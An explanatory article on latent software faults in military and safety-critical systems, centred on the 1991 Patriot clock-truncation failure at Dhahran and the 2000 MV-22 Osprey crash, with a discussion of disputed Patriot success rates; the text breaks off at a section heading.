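# Latent software faults in fielded weapon systems and what they show about autonomy accidents

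## What a latent software fault is

A latent software fault is a defect in a program, or in the specification behind it, that is present in a system already in service but has not yet caused a failure anyone has noticed. Modern weapons depend heavily on software to track incoming missiles, move aircraft control surfaces and calculate positions. Armed forces test this software before they accept it, but testing misses some faults. These do no visible harm until a particular condition occurs, such as a date, a location, or a certain number of hours since the last restart. In 1991, a latent clock error left a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, unable to track an incoming missile.

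Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though in everyday speech people use "bug", "error" and "crash" more or less interchangeably. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that is wrong and may lead to a failure, which is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and it becomes active when the program receives an activation pattern. This is more plainly called the trigger condition, which is the input, place, running time or combination of events that sets the fault off. A latent fault is usually dormant,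 though it may also have been active for years without anybody noticing.

The Zune, a portable music player that Microsoft sold, provides a short example of the sequence. One model froze for the day on 31 December 2008. *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, includes the lines of code responsible. The player stored the date as a count of days from the start of 1980 and used a loop to convert that count into a year. As long as more than 365 days remained, the loop subtracted a year's worth of days and advanced the year by one. For a leap year it subtracted 366 days, but only if more than 366 remained.

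On the last day of 2008, a leap year, the count came down to exactly 366. The loop could stop only when the count was 365 or less, but in a leap year it subtracted days only when the count was more than 366, so it kept repeating with the same count and year. Microsoft's *30GB Zune issues noted today, related to time and the leap year* (2008) attributed the failure to a bug in the clock driver and told owners that the problem would resolve itself on 1 January.

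The fault is the missing instruction for a remainder of exactly 366. The trigger condition is the 366th day of a leap year, the error is a calculation that never finishes, and the failure is a player that stops working. The same code gives the right date on 1,460 of every 1,461 days.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses "accident" only for failures that do unintended harm to people, so a failure that hurts nobody is not an accident. Because weapons are meant to do harm, unintended harm from a weapon means harm to the wrong people, or at the wrong time or place. For military aircraft, it makes sense to count the loss of the aircraft as an accident too, even with nobody aboard.

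Whether a software failure leads to an accident depends largely on the fallback, which is the person, second system or simpler mode that keeps a system safe when its software fails. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a case where very little fallback remained. On 14 September 2004 an air traffic control centre at Palmdale, California, lost all voice contact with the aircraft it was handling, because a countdown timer in the software had reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the fault and was already distributing a patch. In the meantime it had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff did not follow the order. The backup system failed within a minute of starting. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance equipment, which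 did not depend on the centre's software, prevented an accident.

### Why software fails differently from hardware

Software does not wear out as mechanical parts do. The water pumps in a fleet of trucks wear at different rates, so they fail one at a time over several years. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call software "pure design", meaning that its failures always result from design faults, which result from somebody's mistake. A hardware component will eventually fail, and it can fail in circumstances where it worked perfectly the day before. A program fails only if it has a fault, and it will fail again whenever the same input, state and timing recur, until somebody removes the fault. Holloway (2015) makes the same point about wear in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, but adds that it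 may strictly hold only for deterministic software, in which chance plays no part in the result.

The words "in the same state" matter because a running program's state includes whatever it has accumulated since it started. A program can therefore behave well in its first hour and badly in its hundredth with no change to its code. Avižienis and colleagues call this software ageing, and their examples include memory that a program takes and never releases, and rounding errors that accumulate. The Dhahran clock error was a rounding error that grew with running time. A restart clears the accumulated state but doesn't remove the fault, which is why the order at Palmdale made sense as a stopgap.

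Although software is this regular, its failures look random to the people who use it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that users cannot predict every input the system will meet, and developers do not know where the remaining faults are. Engineers therefore have to describe the timing of the next failure with probabilities, much as they do for hardware. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex programs are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to recreate. So even if investigators cannot reproduce a failure in the laboratory, the software may still be faulty.

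The other large difference is that programs are manufactured by exact copying, so every copy has the same faults. On 29 February 2024, a payment system for unstaffed petrol stations in New Zealand failed across the country for about 14 hours. RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024) reports that the supplier, Invenco, serves about 1,200 sites and had run for 15 years without trouble on a leap day. A recent upgrade had introduced the fault. A long clean record with one version of the software is therefore not automatically evidence that the next version is reliable. Copied faults also affect medical implants, and the National Research Council counts more than 200,000 pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in safety recalls for software problems between 1990 and 2000.

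A common-mode failure occurs when several units fail from one shared cause. It undermines the usual remedy for unreliable parts, which is to carry a spare. A spare pump helps because two pumps seldom break at the same time, but a second computer running the same program on the same inputs is likely to fail when the first does. Avižienis and colleagues accept that identical computers can cope with an elusive fault if the system returns to an earlier state and tries again, since the conditions that triggered the fault may not recur in the same combination. They see separately designed programs that do the same job as the only protection against a fault that reproduces reliably.

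### Coding faults and specification faults

The Zune had a coding fault, because its program did not do what its designers wanted. In a specification fault, the program does exactly what the specification requires, but the requirement is wrong or incomplete.

The National Research Council gives a military example, which the *Washington Post* reported in 2002. An American soldier in Afghanistan used a handheld GPS receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike. He saw that the battery was low, changed it, and then pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver replace the coordinates with its own position whenever it started up after a battery change. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers. As far as the published account shows, the receiver worked as designed, and the design would be sensible for a hiker. The council thinks that a hazard analysis should have caught the danger,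 and that a simple remedy was to have the software check that the target was a safe distance away before sending the coordinates.

A program can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, meaning what it is for, rather than against the written description of that function. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one. The dispute matters after an accident. When the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017, the US Navy blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, points out in *Machine Failing* (2024) that such a finding relies on a narrow definition, in which software fails only if the code misses its performance requirements. On a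 broader definition, software that passed every technical requirement can still have failed the people who had to use it.

The specification often omits a rare situation. After an Airbus accident at Warsaw airport, the inquiry found no errors in the braking program. O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, traces the failure to a specification that had not allowed for the circumstances of that landing. In other cases, the specification was adequate until conditions changed. The Ariane 4 rocket's navigation software was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the new rocket exploded. Every specification rests on operating assumptions, which are conditions of use that designers take for granted and seldom write down.

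Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, discusses the Ariane case in a column in Communications of the ACM and makes a much broader claim. She writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has looked at came from faulty coding of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. That is strong testimony, but it depends heavily on the word "complete". If a programmer mishandles a rare case, one can nearly always say that the requirements should have covered it, which turns the coding fault into a specification fault. Some faults clearly belong to one category or the other, but others are hard to classify. Her point about testing still holds, because a test compares a program with its requirements and so can pass a program whose requirements are dangerous.

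### Normal accidents and autonomous weapons

The examples so far have each had one fault and one trigger. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in which no single fault explains much. He used the term "normal accident" for an accident that arises from unforeseen interactions in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts, a phrase UNIDIR quotes, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that these systems can be expected to have them, however rarely. Ding cites a 1979 false alarm in which American computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack when data from a training tape coincided with a momentary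 circuit failure at a ground station. Scholars disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

### The choice of cases

The cases below meet three conditions, with one exception. First, the system was military and was in service or at least in the hands of service crews. Second, software contributed, according to an investigation or official account. Third, testing had not covered the trigger. The uncrewed combat aircraft that crashed in 2026 does not meet the first condition because it was a prototype, but it is included because it flies itself.

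These conditions exclude many accidents in which software played a part, such as the *McCain* collision. Ding puts much of the blame for that collision on how the Navy acquired the ship's navigation software. The crew saw the confusing control panel every day, so no rare condition was needed to expose the problem. The conditions also make it impossible to estimate how common latent faults are, because the cases omit faults that testers caught and faults still in service that have not yet been triggered.

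Software failures can also be hard to investigate because they leave little evidence. Investigators can examine a broken wing spar's fracture under a microscope, but running a program rarely changes it, so a software failure may leave only logs. The National Research Council warns that investigators need the design documents and a full understanding of the code to interpret those logs. The only people with that knowledge may work for the manufacturer, which has an interest in the findings. Military secrecy makes this worse, because a service can acknowledge that software was involved but withhold the details. For some failures, the exact cause, whether a faulty line of code or a missing requirement, therefore remains unpublished. The fullest account may then be a manufacturer's statement or a retired officer's recollection, both of which are weaker evidence than an investigation that had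 access to the code.

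## The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

At 8:32 p.m. on 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse in a suburb of Dhahran that American troops were using as a barracks. The explosion and fire killed 28 soldiers. Counts of the injured range from 97, in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, to 110 hospital admissions, in *Casualty management* (1999), a medical study of the attack. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting Dhahran Air Base, was operating, but its radar never tracked the missile and its crew did not fire.

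The public evidence is better than for most military software failures because outside investigators saw the code. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for the US Congress, describes in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) how its auditors interviewed the officials who maintained the software and then checked the Army's explanation against the programs, down to the machine instructions that caused the error. However, there is no known recording of what Alpha Battery's computer did that evening. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), a Seattle Times article based on internal documents, reports that Army investigators concluded a software fault was the most likely cause, but that nobody would ever know the exact cause for certain.

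A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station, a communications group and eight launchers. Its main computer, a 1970s design, had a fairly limited ability to do precise calculations. The designers expected the system to fight in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles an hour. They also expected a battery to operate at one site for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries instead generally stayed in permanent positions, and their targets were Scuds that flew at about Mach 5. By the evening of the attack, Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

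The Army knew about the difference in speed and had worked on it. *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis's (1992) testimony to Congress for GAO, describes the changes. By 1988 the Army had modified the software to detect and track certain Soviet ballistic missiles, which flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. Iraq's extended-range Scud, the Al-Hussein, flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, and the Patriot could not engage it when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Army and its main contractor modified the software again in less than a week. The Army did not give the other assumption, about running time, similar attention until two weeks before the attack.

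### The range gate

A radar picks up many echoes that don't come from an incoming missile, so the Patriot used a "range gate" to limit how many its computer had to process.

While the system searched for targets, the radar sent out pulses and the computer processed the echoes from the entire beam. When an echo had the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the missile's last position, its velocity and the time elapsed to predict where a Scud would be at the next look. The range gate was a window around that predicted point. If the system detected an object inside the gate at the next look, it confirmed that the object was a Scud and continued tracking it by processing only the part of the beam within the gate.

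The system ignored everything outside the window, so it did not treat a missile there as a target, even if the radar had clearly detected it a moment earlier. The prediction also depended on accurate timing. If the time is wrong by a tenth of a second, a missile travelling at two kilometres per second will be 200 metres from its predicted position.

People could do little to make up for this. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion that included Alpha Battery, was watching a monitor in an underground bunker. The Seattle Times reported that he saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base and saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At two kilometres per second, a missile covers 20 miles in about 16 seconds. A retired officer from the Patriot project gave *Aviation Week* a similar account, which *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991) summarised for an online discussion group. By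 the officer's account, the crew had been told of the missile by voice and by data link but could not engage it because their display showed no target.

According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, a second Patriot battery was in range of the Scud but was out of operation that evening. It might not have helped as a fallback, since it presumably ran the same software. But if its crew had restarted it more recently, its range gate would have been in the right place.

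### The clock arithmetic

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started, and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a position, the program had to convert that count into seconds, which means multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, much as one third has none in decimal. It begins

0.0001 1001 1001 1001 1001 1001 1001...

and repeats without end. The computer's registers were 24 bits long, so it had to cut the number off.

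Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, worked backwards from the published errors to find out where. As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explained in July 1992, keeping 23 binary digits after the point gives a value of

0.1 × (1 − 2^-20).

Because the binary digits of 0.1 repeat, the digits that the computer dropped are the same sequence as 0.1, moved 20 places to the right, so they are worth 0.1 × 2^-20. That is about 9.5 × 10^-8, or roughly a ten-millionth of a second per clock tick.

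The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour. After 8 hours, or 288,000 ticks, the converted time was 0.0275 seconds short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it was 0.3433 seconds short. GAO listed these errors and how far each one moved the range gate from its target. The last column below is that distance divided by the gate width, estimated from GAO's figures as 275 metres.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate's width |
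|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. If that shift was 55 metres, the whole gate is about 275 metres wide. Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office said that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The target starts at the centre of the gate, so a shift of half the width puts it at the edge. After 100 hours, the Scud would have been about 550 metres beyond the edge.

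GAO's figures are not fully consistent. In its table, dividing the shift by the clock error gives a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second throughout. In its text, GAO gives the Scud's speed as Mach 5, or 3,750 miles an hour, which is about 1,680 metres per second. At that speed, a clock error of 0.3433 seconds would move the gate by about 575 metres rather than 687. Davis's speeds for the Al-Hussein convert to roughly 1,980 to 2,190 metres per second, so GAO probably used a more exact speed for the table and a rounded one in the text.

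The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. The Israeli measurement was a percentage, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so a shift of 20 percent after 8 hours becomes 250 percent after 100 hours. This calculation does not require the missile's exact speed, but it assumes that the Scud at Dhahran flew about as fast as the ones the Israelis had recorded.

### Why the error did not cancel

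Skeel noticed that this arithmetic could not be the whole explanation. To place the range gate, the program uses the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the computer started. If it converts both pulse times with the same slight inaccuracy, both come out too small by nearly the same amount, and the error almost disappears when it subtracts one from the other.

Suppose that two pulses are one second apart and the computer has been running for 100 hours. Each converted time is about 0.3433 seconds short. Subtracting them gives an interval that is wrong by about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud travels two millimetres. If t₁ and t₂ are the true times of the two pulses, the calculated interval is

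(t₂ − t₁) × (1 − 2^-20),

and its error depends on the gap between the pulses, however long the computer has been running.

Skeel made further inquiries and found out what had gone wrong. The software was in assembly language, a low-level form of code, and was about 20 years old. When programmers modified it to cope with fast ballistic missiles in the Gulf conflict, they added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this more accurate conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The program therefore subtracted a truncated time for one pulse from a more accurate time for another. If the later time is treated as exact, the interval becomes

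t₂ − t₁ × (1 − 2^-20) = (t₂ − t₁) + t₁ × 2^-20.

The last term is the entire clock error accumulated since the restart. In the example, the program would calculate an interval of 1.3433 seconds instead of one second. It would therefore place the search area for the Scud nearly 700 metres too far along the missile's path.

Skeel does not name the people he asked, and GAO does not mention the subroutine. But GAO's table supports his explanation. The shifts it lists equal the missile's speed multiplied by the full clock error, as expected if the program had truncated only one of the two times.

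If Skeel is right, the harm to tracking arose because programmers had made some of the time conversions more accurate and left others as they were. The truncation alone would have done almost no harm, so the popular story, in which a tiny rounding error grew until it defeated the Patriot, would be incomplete. The dangerous fault would have been only about six months old at the time of the attack, though part of the code behind it dated from the 1970s. It would also have been a coding fault, assuming that the programmers meant to use the new conversion wherever the program needed it.

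It is less clear whether the specification was also at fault. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, points out that GAO never says whether the written requirements limited running time. "A few hours at one site" may have been only an expectation. If the requirements set no limit, the program should still have worked after 100 hours, but if they did set one, the Army was using the system outside its specification and somebody needed to tell the crews.

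Ladkin also discusses a question from Martyn Thomas, who asked on a system safety mailing list why the program needed the time since start-up at all. Ladkin sees two design mistakes. The program stored time in a form unsuited to the calculation, and it relied on a clock reading that had no physical connection with the missile's flight. Correcting either would have been enough. Skeel's account answers much of Thomas's question, because the program did use an interval, but calculated it from two readings of a clock that had been running since the restart. Ladkin's analysis is weaker on the events, because he describes a badly aimed interceptor when Alpha Battery never launched one.

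### The two weeks before the attack

Israeli forces recorded the shift before the Americans knew about it. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to use portable ones because they believed the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used them on the batteries they controlled and gave the data to the US Army.

The American decision was understandable, since a battery that shuts down during an attack can't protect anyone. But it left the Army without detailed measurements from its own batteries, so it had to base software changes on crew reports, other intelligence and the Israeli recordings. The shutdown that the decision was meant to prevent would also have helped Alpha Battery.

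On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. Officials there thought that the Israelis were using the system in an unusual way, and assumed that nobody else ran a battery for 8 hours or more at a time. They nevertheless confirmed that the system was losing accuracy and wrote a correction, which they released in a new version of the software on 16 February. GAO found that they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. A simple calculation gives 20 hours, by which time the gate would have shifted by 50 percent.

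The officials had treated the problem as a minor loss of accuracy. An Army memo of 20 February listed the correction among several software improvements. The program office later said it had not considered the change significant because nobody had seen such a tracking problem before.

On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. It did not define "very long". Officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The Seattle Times, whose report appeared six months before GAO's, stated that the technicians sent no alert at all. GAO's account is probably the better one, since its auditors interviewed the officials and gave the date of the message. Whether the message was sent would have made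 little difference to a crew in Saudi Arabia, because a warning without a number of hours gave them no reason to think it applied to them.

Alpha Battery had been running for at least 100 hours when the attack came, so its last restart was no later than the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the warning. By GAO's estimate, it would have lost the ability to track a Scud after about 20 hours, or by around midday on the 22nd. It then remained on duty in that condition for more than three days.

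The crew may have had no sign that anything was wrong. The Department of Defense lists only one Scud attack on Dhahran in the meantime, by two missiles early on 23 February. One did not threaten the defended area and the other broke up in flight, so a failure to fire at either would not have stood out. The published accounts do not say whether Alpha Battery's radar tracked either missile.

The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to the Army documents, and reached Dhahran on the 26th, according to GAO. Both dates can be correct if the tape spent two days in transit within the country. The Army attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Installing a new version also meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict.

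Restarting the system was much simpler. It took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, which removed the accumulated error. Restarting every 8 hours would have kept the shift to 20 percent or less and taken less than five minutes a day. Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the Army Staff director, acknowledged in a memo of 14 June that a restart would have made the failure less likely. The Army's public statement nine days earlier had not mentioned this.

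Crews usually switched their computers off briefly after several hours, so most batteries were already applying the remedy. But nobody had told them that tracking depended on it. Unlike the air traffic control staff at Palmdale, the Dhahran crew had no order to restart, so they could stop doing it without anyone realising that they had given up a safeguard.

Other explanations appeared in the months after the attack. At one press briefing, the lack of response was attributed to the warehouse's location and the path of the debris from a disintegrating Scud. A senior officer told reporters that the missile had started to tumble, which took it outside the limits within which the Patriot would attack. The retired officer whose account Orr summarised thought that this Scud had flown faster than usual and exceeded limits that the programmers had set on certain variables. He also said that tests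 had failed to reproduce the conditions.

GAO's explanation has stronger evidence than any of these because its auditors examined the instructions that produced the error. It also doesn't require the missile to have been unusual, since a battery whose gate had shifted by 250 percent could not have tracked even an ordinary Scud. Testers may have had trouble reproducing the failure because they began with a freshly started computer, though this is a guess. After the war, the Project Office ran an endurance test to check whether long running times caused other problems.

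Some of these explanations are compatible, however. The Department of Defense confirms that the Scud broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, so it might have been a difficult target even for a battery with a correct clock.

### The dispute over the Patriot's success against Scuds

With the correct software, Alpha Battery would probably have had a target to fire at. It is much harder to say whether the battery would have stopped the warhead, because nobody knows how often the Patriot succeeded against the Scuds it engaged.

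During the war, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush claimed 41 out of 42, as Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalled in 1992. Official estimates then fell from 100 percent to 96, 80, 70 and finally 52 percent, according to the summary in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. By then the Army was highly confident of having destroyed only 25 percent of the warheads it had targeted.

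Part of the confusion came from what the Army counted as a success. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the definitions. In a "warhead kill", the Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode or burn in the air, or turned it into a dud. In a "mission kill", it diverted the Scud so that it caused no significant damage on the ground in the defended area. Either would have saved the barracks, but a mission kill is difficult to verify because a Scud can miss a city without being diverted.

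The system's reports were unreliable too. A Patriot missile explodes near its target and sprays it with fragments. The computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile detonated close to where it had calculated the Scud to be, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to work. The House committee also found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were fired at debris or false targets. Scuds often broke up on the way down, and the pieces confused the radar.

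A battery could print out a missile's track only if an officer pressed a button at that moment, and Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills that the Army claimed. Much of the remaining evidence came from ground searches, which Davis severely criticised. A single engineer carried out the main study of ground damage in Saudi Arabia over 24 days, often reaching a site after others had filled in the crater and removed the debris. In his draft report, he assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless somebody had found warhead damage, although some units had not looked for any. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

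Later that year, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the engagements in which the Army was most confident. It found strong evidence of a warhead kill, such as Patriot fragments or fragment holes in a recovered Scud, in about 9 percent of all engagements. In another 16 percent the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. Together these make up the Army's 25 percent. The true success rate could be higher than 9 percent, because that figure includes only engagements with strong evidence. GAO concluded in the report's subtitle that the data to settle the question did not exist.

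Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, went further. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992), he told Congress that the Patriot's success rate might be well under 10 percent and possibly zero. Television footage he had studied showed Patriots exploding hundreds of metres or more from their targets in nearly all of about 25 attempts. He explained that a Patriot's fragments spread out so quickly that they are unlikely to hit anything more than 5 to 10 metres away.

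Postol also calculated how unlikely his footage would be if the Army were right. If the Patriot stopped 80 percent of Scuds in Saudi Arabia and crews fired three interceptors at each, each interceptor would have to succeed about 42 percent of the time. The odds against filming 25 misses and one hit would then be more than 60,000 to 1. If the Patriot stopped only 40 percent of Scuds, the odds would still be about 17 to 1. The calculation assumes that the filmed engagements were a random sample and that Postol could tell a miss from a hit.

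His critics mainly attacked the second assumption. Peter Zimmerman, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that a Scud moves so far between one video frame and the next that a successful intercept will nearly always look like a late explosion behind the target. GAO consulted experts in universities, industry and government, and concluded in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) that the tapes could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, while the cameras at missile tests recorded 120 to 250. The experts added that nobody can measure a miss distance from a single camera, and that some tapes might be splices of different engagements. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos.

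The slow frame rate alone does not discredit Postol's evidence, because the experts estimated that it could introduce an error of up to 70 metres, and he reported misses of several hundred metres. The objection about distance is more serious, because he had to estimate the scale of each scene from an assumed missile speed and the size of the fireball. He assumed the fireball was about 100 metres across, but officials at the White Sands test range produced a daytime photograph of a burst about ten metres across.

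The argument over the Patriot's performance went on for years. Lewis and Postol complained in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993) that the Army had ignored the videotapes altogether in its assessments. A review panel's report, *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan et al., 1999), found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and those from the videos, and judged the technical objections to the video analysis "largely wanting". Defenders of the Patriot replied in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Postol and Lewis had defined success so strictly that they were almost guaranteed to find total failure.

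The Army never accepted the lowest figures. At the hearing in April 1992, Major General Jay Garner called the Patriot's work "a miracle performance". He conceded that the Army had no scientific proof of success, but said it had collected the best data it could in a war. He also presented a revised assessment that Patriots had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 70 percent of the Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, argued that with more than 30 Scuds falling in inhabited areas of each country, there should have been far more destruction unless something was stopping the warheads. The House committee replied that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds, so light damage did not prove an interception.

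Postol suspected that software caused another kind of failure. Footage from Tel Aviv, Riyadh and Dhahran showed Patriots turning over or flying low and diving into the ground, on remarkably similar paths in each place. He noted that the Tel Aviv system was still in automatic mode, which counted against suggestions that its operators were at fault. A shared software fault would produce similar failures in separate batteries. But he inferred the fault from flight paths, without access to the code, so his claim is much less secure than GAO's finding about the clock.

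Whether a working Alpha Battery would have stopped the Scud that hit the barracks depends heavily on whose estimate of the Patriot's success rate one uses. At the Army's rate for Saudi Arabia, the battery would probably have hit the missile, though that might not have saved the people below. If the true rate was close to the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, the warhead would probably have got through anyway. Neither rate necessarily applies to this missile, which was breaking up as it fell. It is fairly safe to say that the clock fault kept Alpha Battery from firing, but nobody has shown that the soldiers would have lived if it had fired.

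## The Osprey crash of December 2000

On the evening of 11 December 2000, a Marine Corps MV-22 Osprey crashed in a marsh near Jacksonville, North Carolina, killing all four Marines aboard. A hydraulic line had burst 30 seconds earlier. The crew followed the procedure in their flight manual and pressed a reset button, but a software fault caused each press to disturb the aircraft. The reset caused the harm in this case, whereas a restart at Dhahran would have cleared the accumulated clock error.

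The Osprey is a tilt-rotor, a design that *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes as unique among crewed military aircraft. Each wingtip has a large rotor attached to a housing called a nacelle. The nacelles point upwards to let the aircraft take off and hover like a helicopter, and forwards to let it fly like an aeroplane. Computers control the rotors and the other moving surfaces using a flight control law, the software rules that turn the pilots' commands and the sensor readings into movements.

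The aircraft belonged to a service squadron, Marine Medium Tiltrotor Training Squadron 204, but the Osprey was not yet in full-rate production. Bell and Boeing had been building it in small batches since 1997. According to Nextgov's *Corps cites software failure in Osprey crash*, Pentagon officials were days away from deciding whether to begin full production.

Major General Martin Berndt presented the findings of a Marine Corps legal investigation to reporters on 5 April 2001. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, four outside experts whom the Secretary of Defense appointed after the crash, also published its findings that spring. The panel relied on the Marine Corps' findings and its own interviews, and did not investigate the accident independently. Unlike the Patriot battery, the Osprey carried recorders that survived, so the order of events is fairly certain, though the faulty code is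 not public.

### The last 30 seconds

CNN's *Military Investigation Finds Faulty Construction of V-22 Osprey* (2001), a transcript of Berndt's briefing, gives the times. The Osprey took off at 5:47 p.m. to practise night flying. By 7:17 it had completed the third of four planned radar approaches to New River air station. It turned north, accelerated to 180 knots, climbed to 1,600 feet and tilted its nacelles forwards. As air traffic controllers directed it through a series of left turns, the crew slowed to 160 knots. The nacelles automatically began to tilt back up, because the wing produces less lift at lower speeds.

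At 7:23:40 a main hydraulic line in the left nacelle burst. The flight control computers detected the problem and stopped the nacelles partway through their rotation. The reset button for the primary flight control system lit up, and a warning tone sounded. One of the two pilots, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Murphy or Lieutenant Colonel Keith Sweaney, pressed the button.

The software responded by commanding rapid changes in rotor pitch, the angle of the blades, which determines how hard each rotor pulls. The aircraft sped up and slowed down. The crew pressed the button eight to ten times in the last 20 seconds. Gilmore (2001) reports in *Hydraulic, Software Failures Downed Osprey, Marines Say* that the aircraft became less stable with each press. It lost speed and height, and its nose swung to the left. It then stalled, meaning its wing no longer produced enough lift to hold it up, and hit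 the ground nose first at 7:24:10. Staff Sergeant Avely Runnels and Sergeant Jason Buyck died with the two pilots.

Nextgov reported that nothing happened when the pilot first pressed the button, but Berndt said that press started the chain of events. Years later, a member of a system safety mailing list suggested that the pilot had failed to hold the button in. Ladkin (2016), in *Osprey*, replied that he had seen no sign of this in the published findings. Every press had an effect, and the effects made the aircraft harder to control.

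### Why the rotors responded differently

The Osprey has three hydraulic systems. Their pressurised fluid drives actuators that move each rotor's swashplate, which sets the angle of the blades. Two systems normally power the actuators for each rotor, and the third can take over if one of them fails. If a line leaks before it reaches a switching valve in the nacelle, the valve brings in the backup and the aircraft loses no control power. But between that valve and the actuators, the main system and its backup share a short stretch of line. The burst was in this stretch, so the left rotor lost both.

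Ladkin (2001), in *Partial Causal Analysis of the December 2000 Osprey Accident*, sets out what remained:

| Hydraulic system | Left rotor | Right rotor |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Lost | Lost |
| System 2 | Working | Working |
| System 3 | Cut off | Working |

The left rotor's actuators still worked, but with one system instead of two they moved more slowly. Simulations had shown that a pilot could fly the aircraft with this failure alone, although the flight manual described its handling as "severely degraded" and advised landing as soon as possible.

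When a pilot pressed the reset button, the software commanded changes in the pitch of both rotors. The right rotor responded faster than the left, so for a moment they produced different amounts of thrust. Because the rotors are at the ends of the wing, even a modest difference has a strong turning effect. The nacelles had stopped partway, so each rotor was pulling the aircraft both upwards and forwards, and a difference in thrust would tend to roll the aircraft and swing its nose sideways. The next press came before the crew had much time to recover.

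The panel thought a helicopter was unlikely to lose directional control in this way, though a propeller aircraft with two engines and computerised controls might. It is unclear whether the reset also commanded pitch changes when the hydraulics were working properly. If it did, both rotors would have responded at the same rate, which may be why nobody had noticed any harm.

### What was wrong with the software

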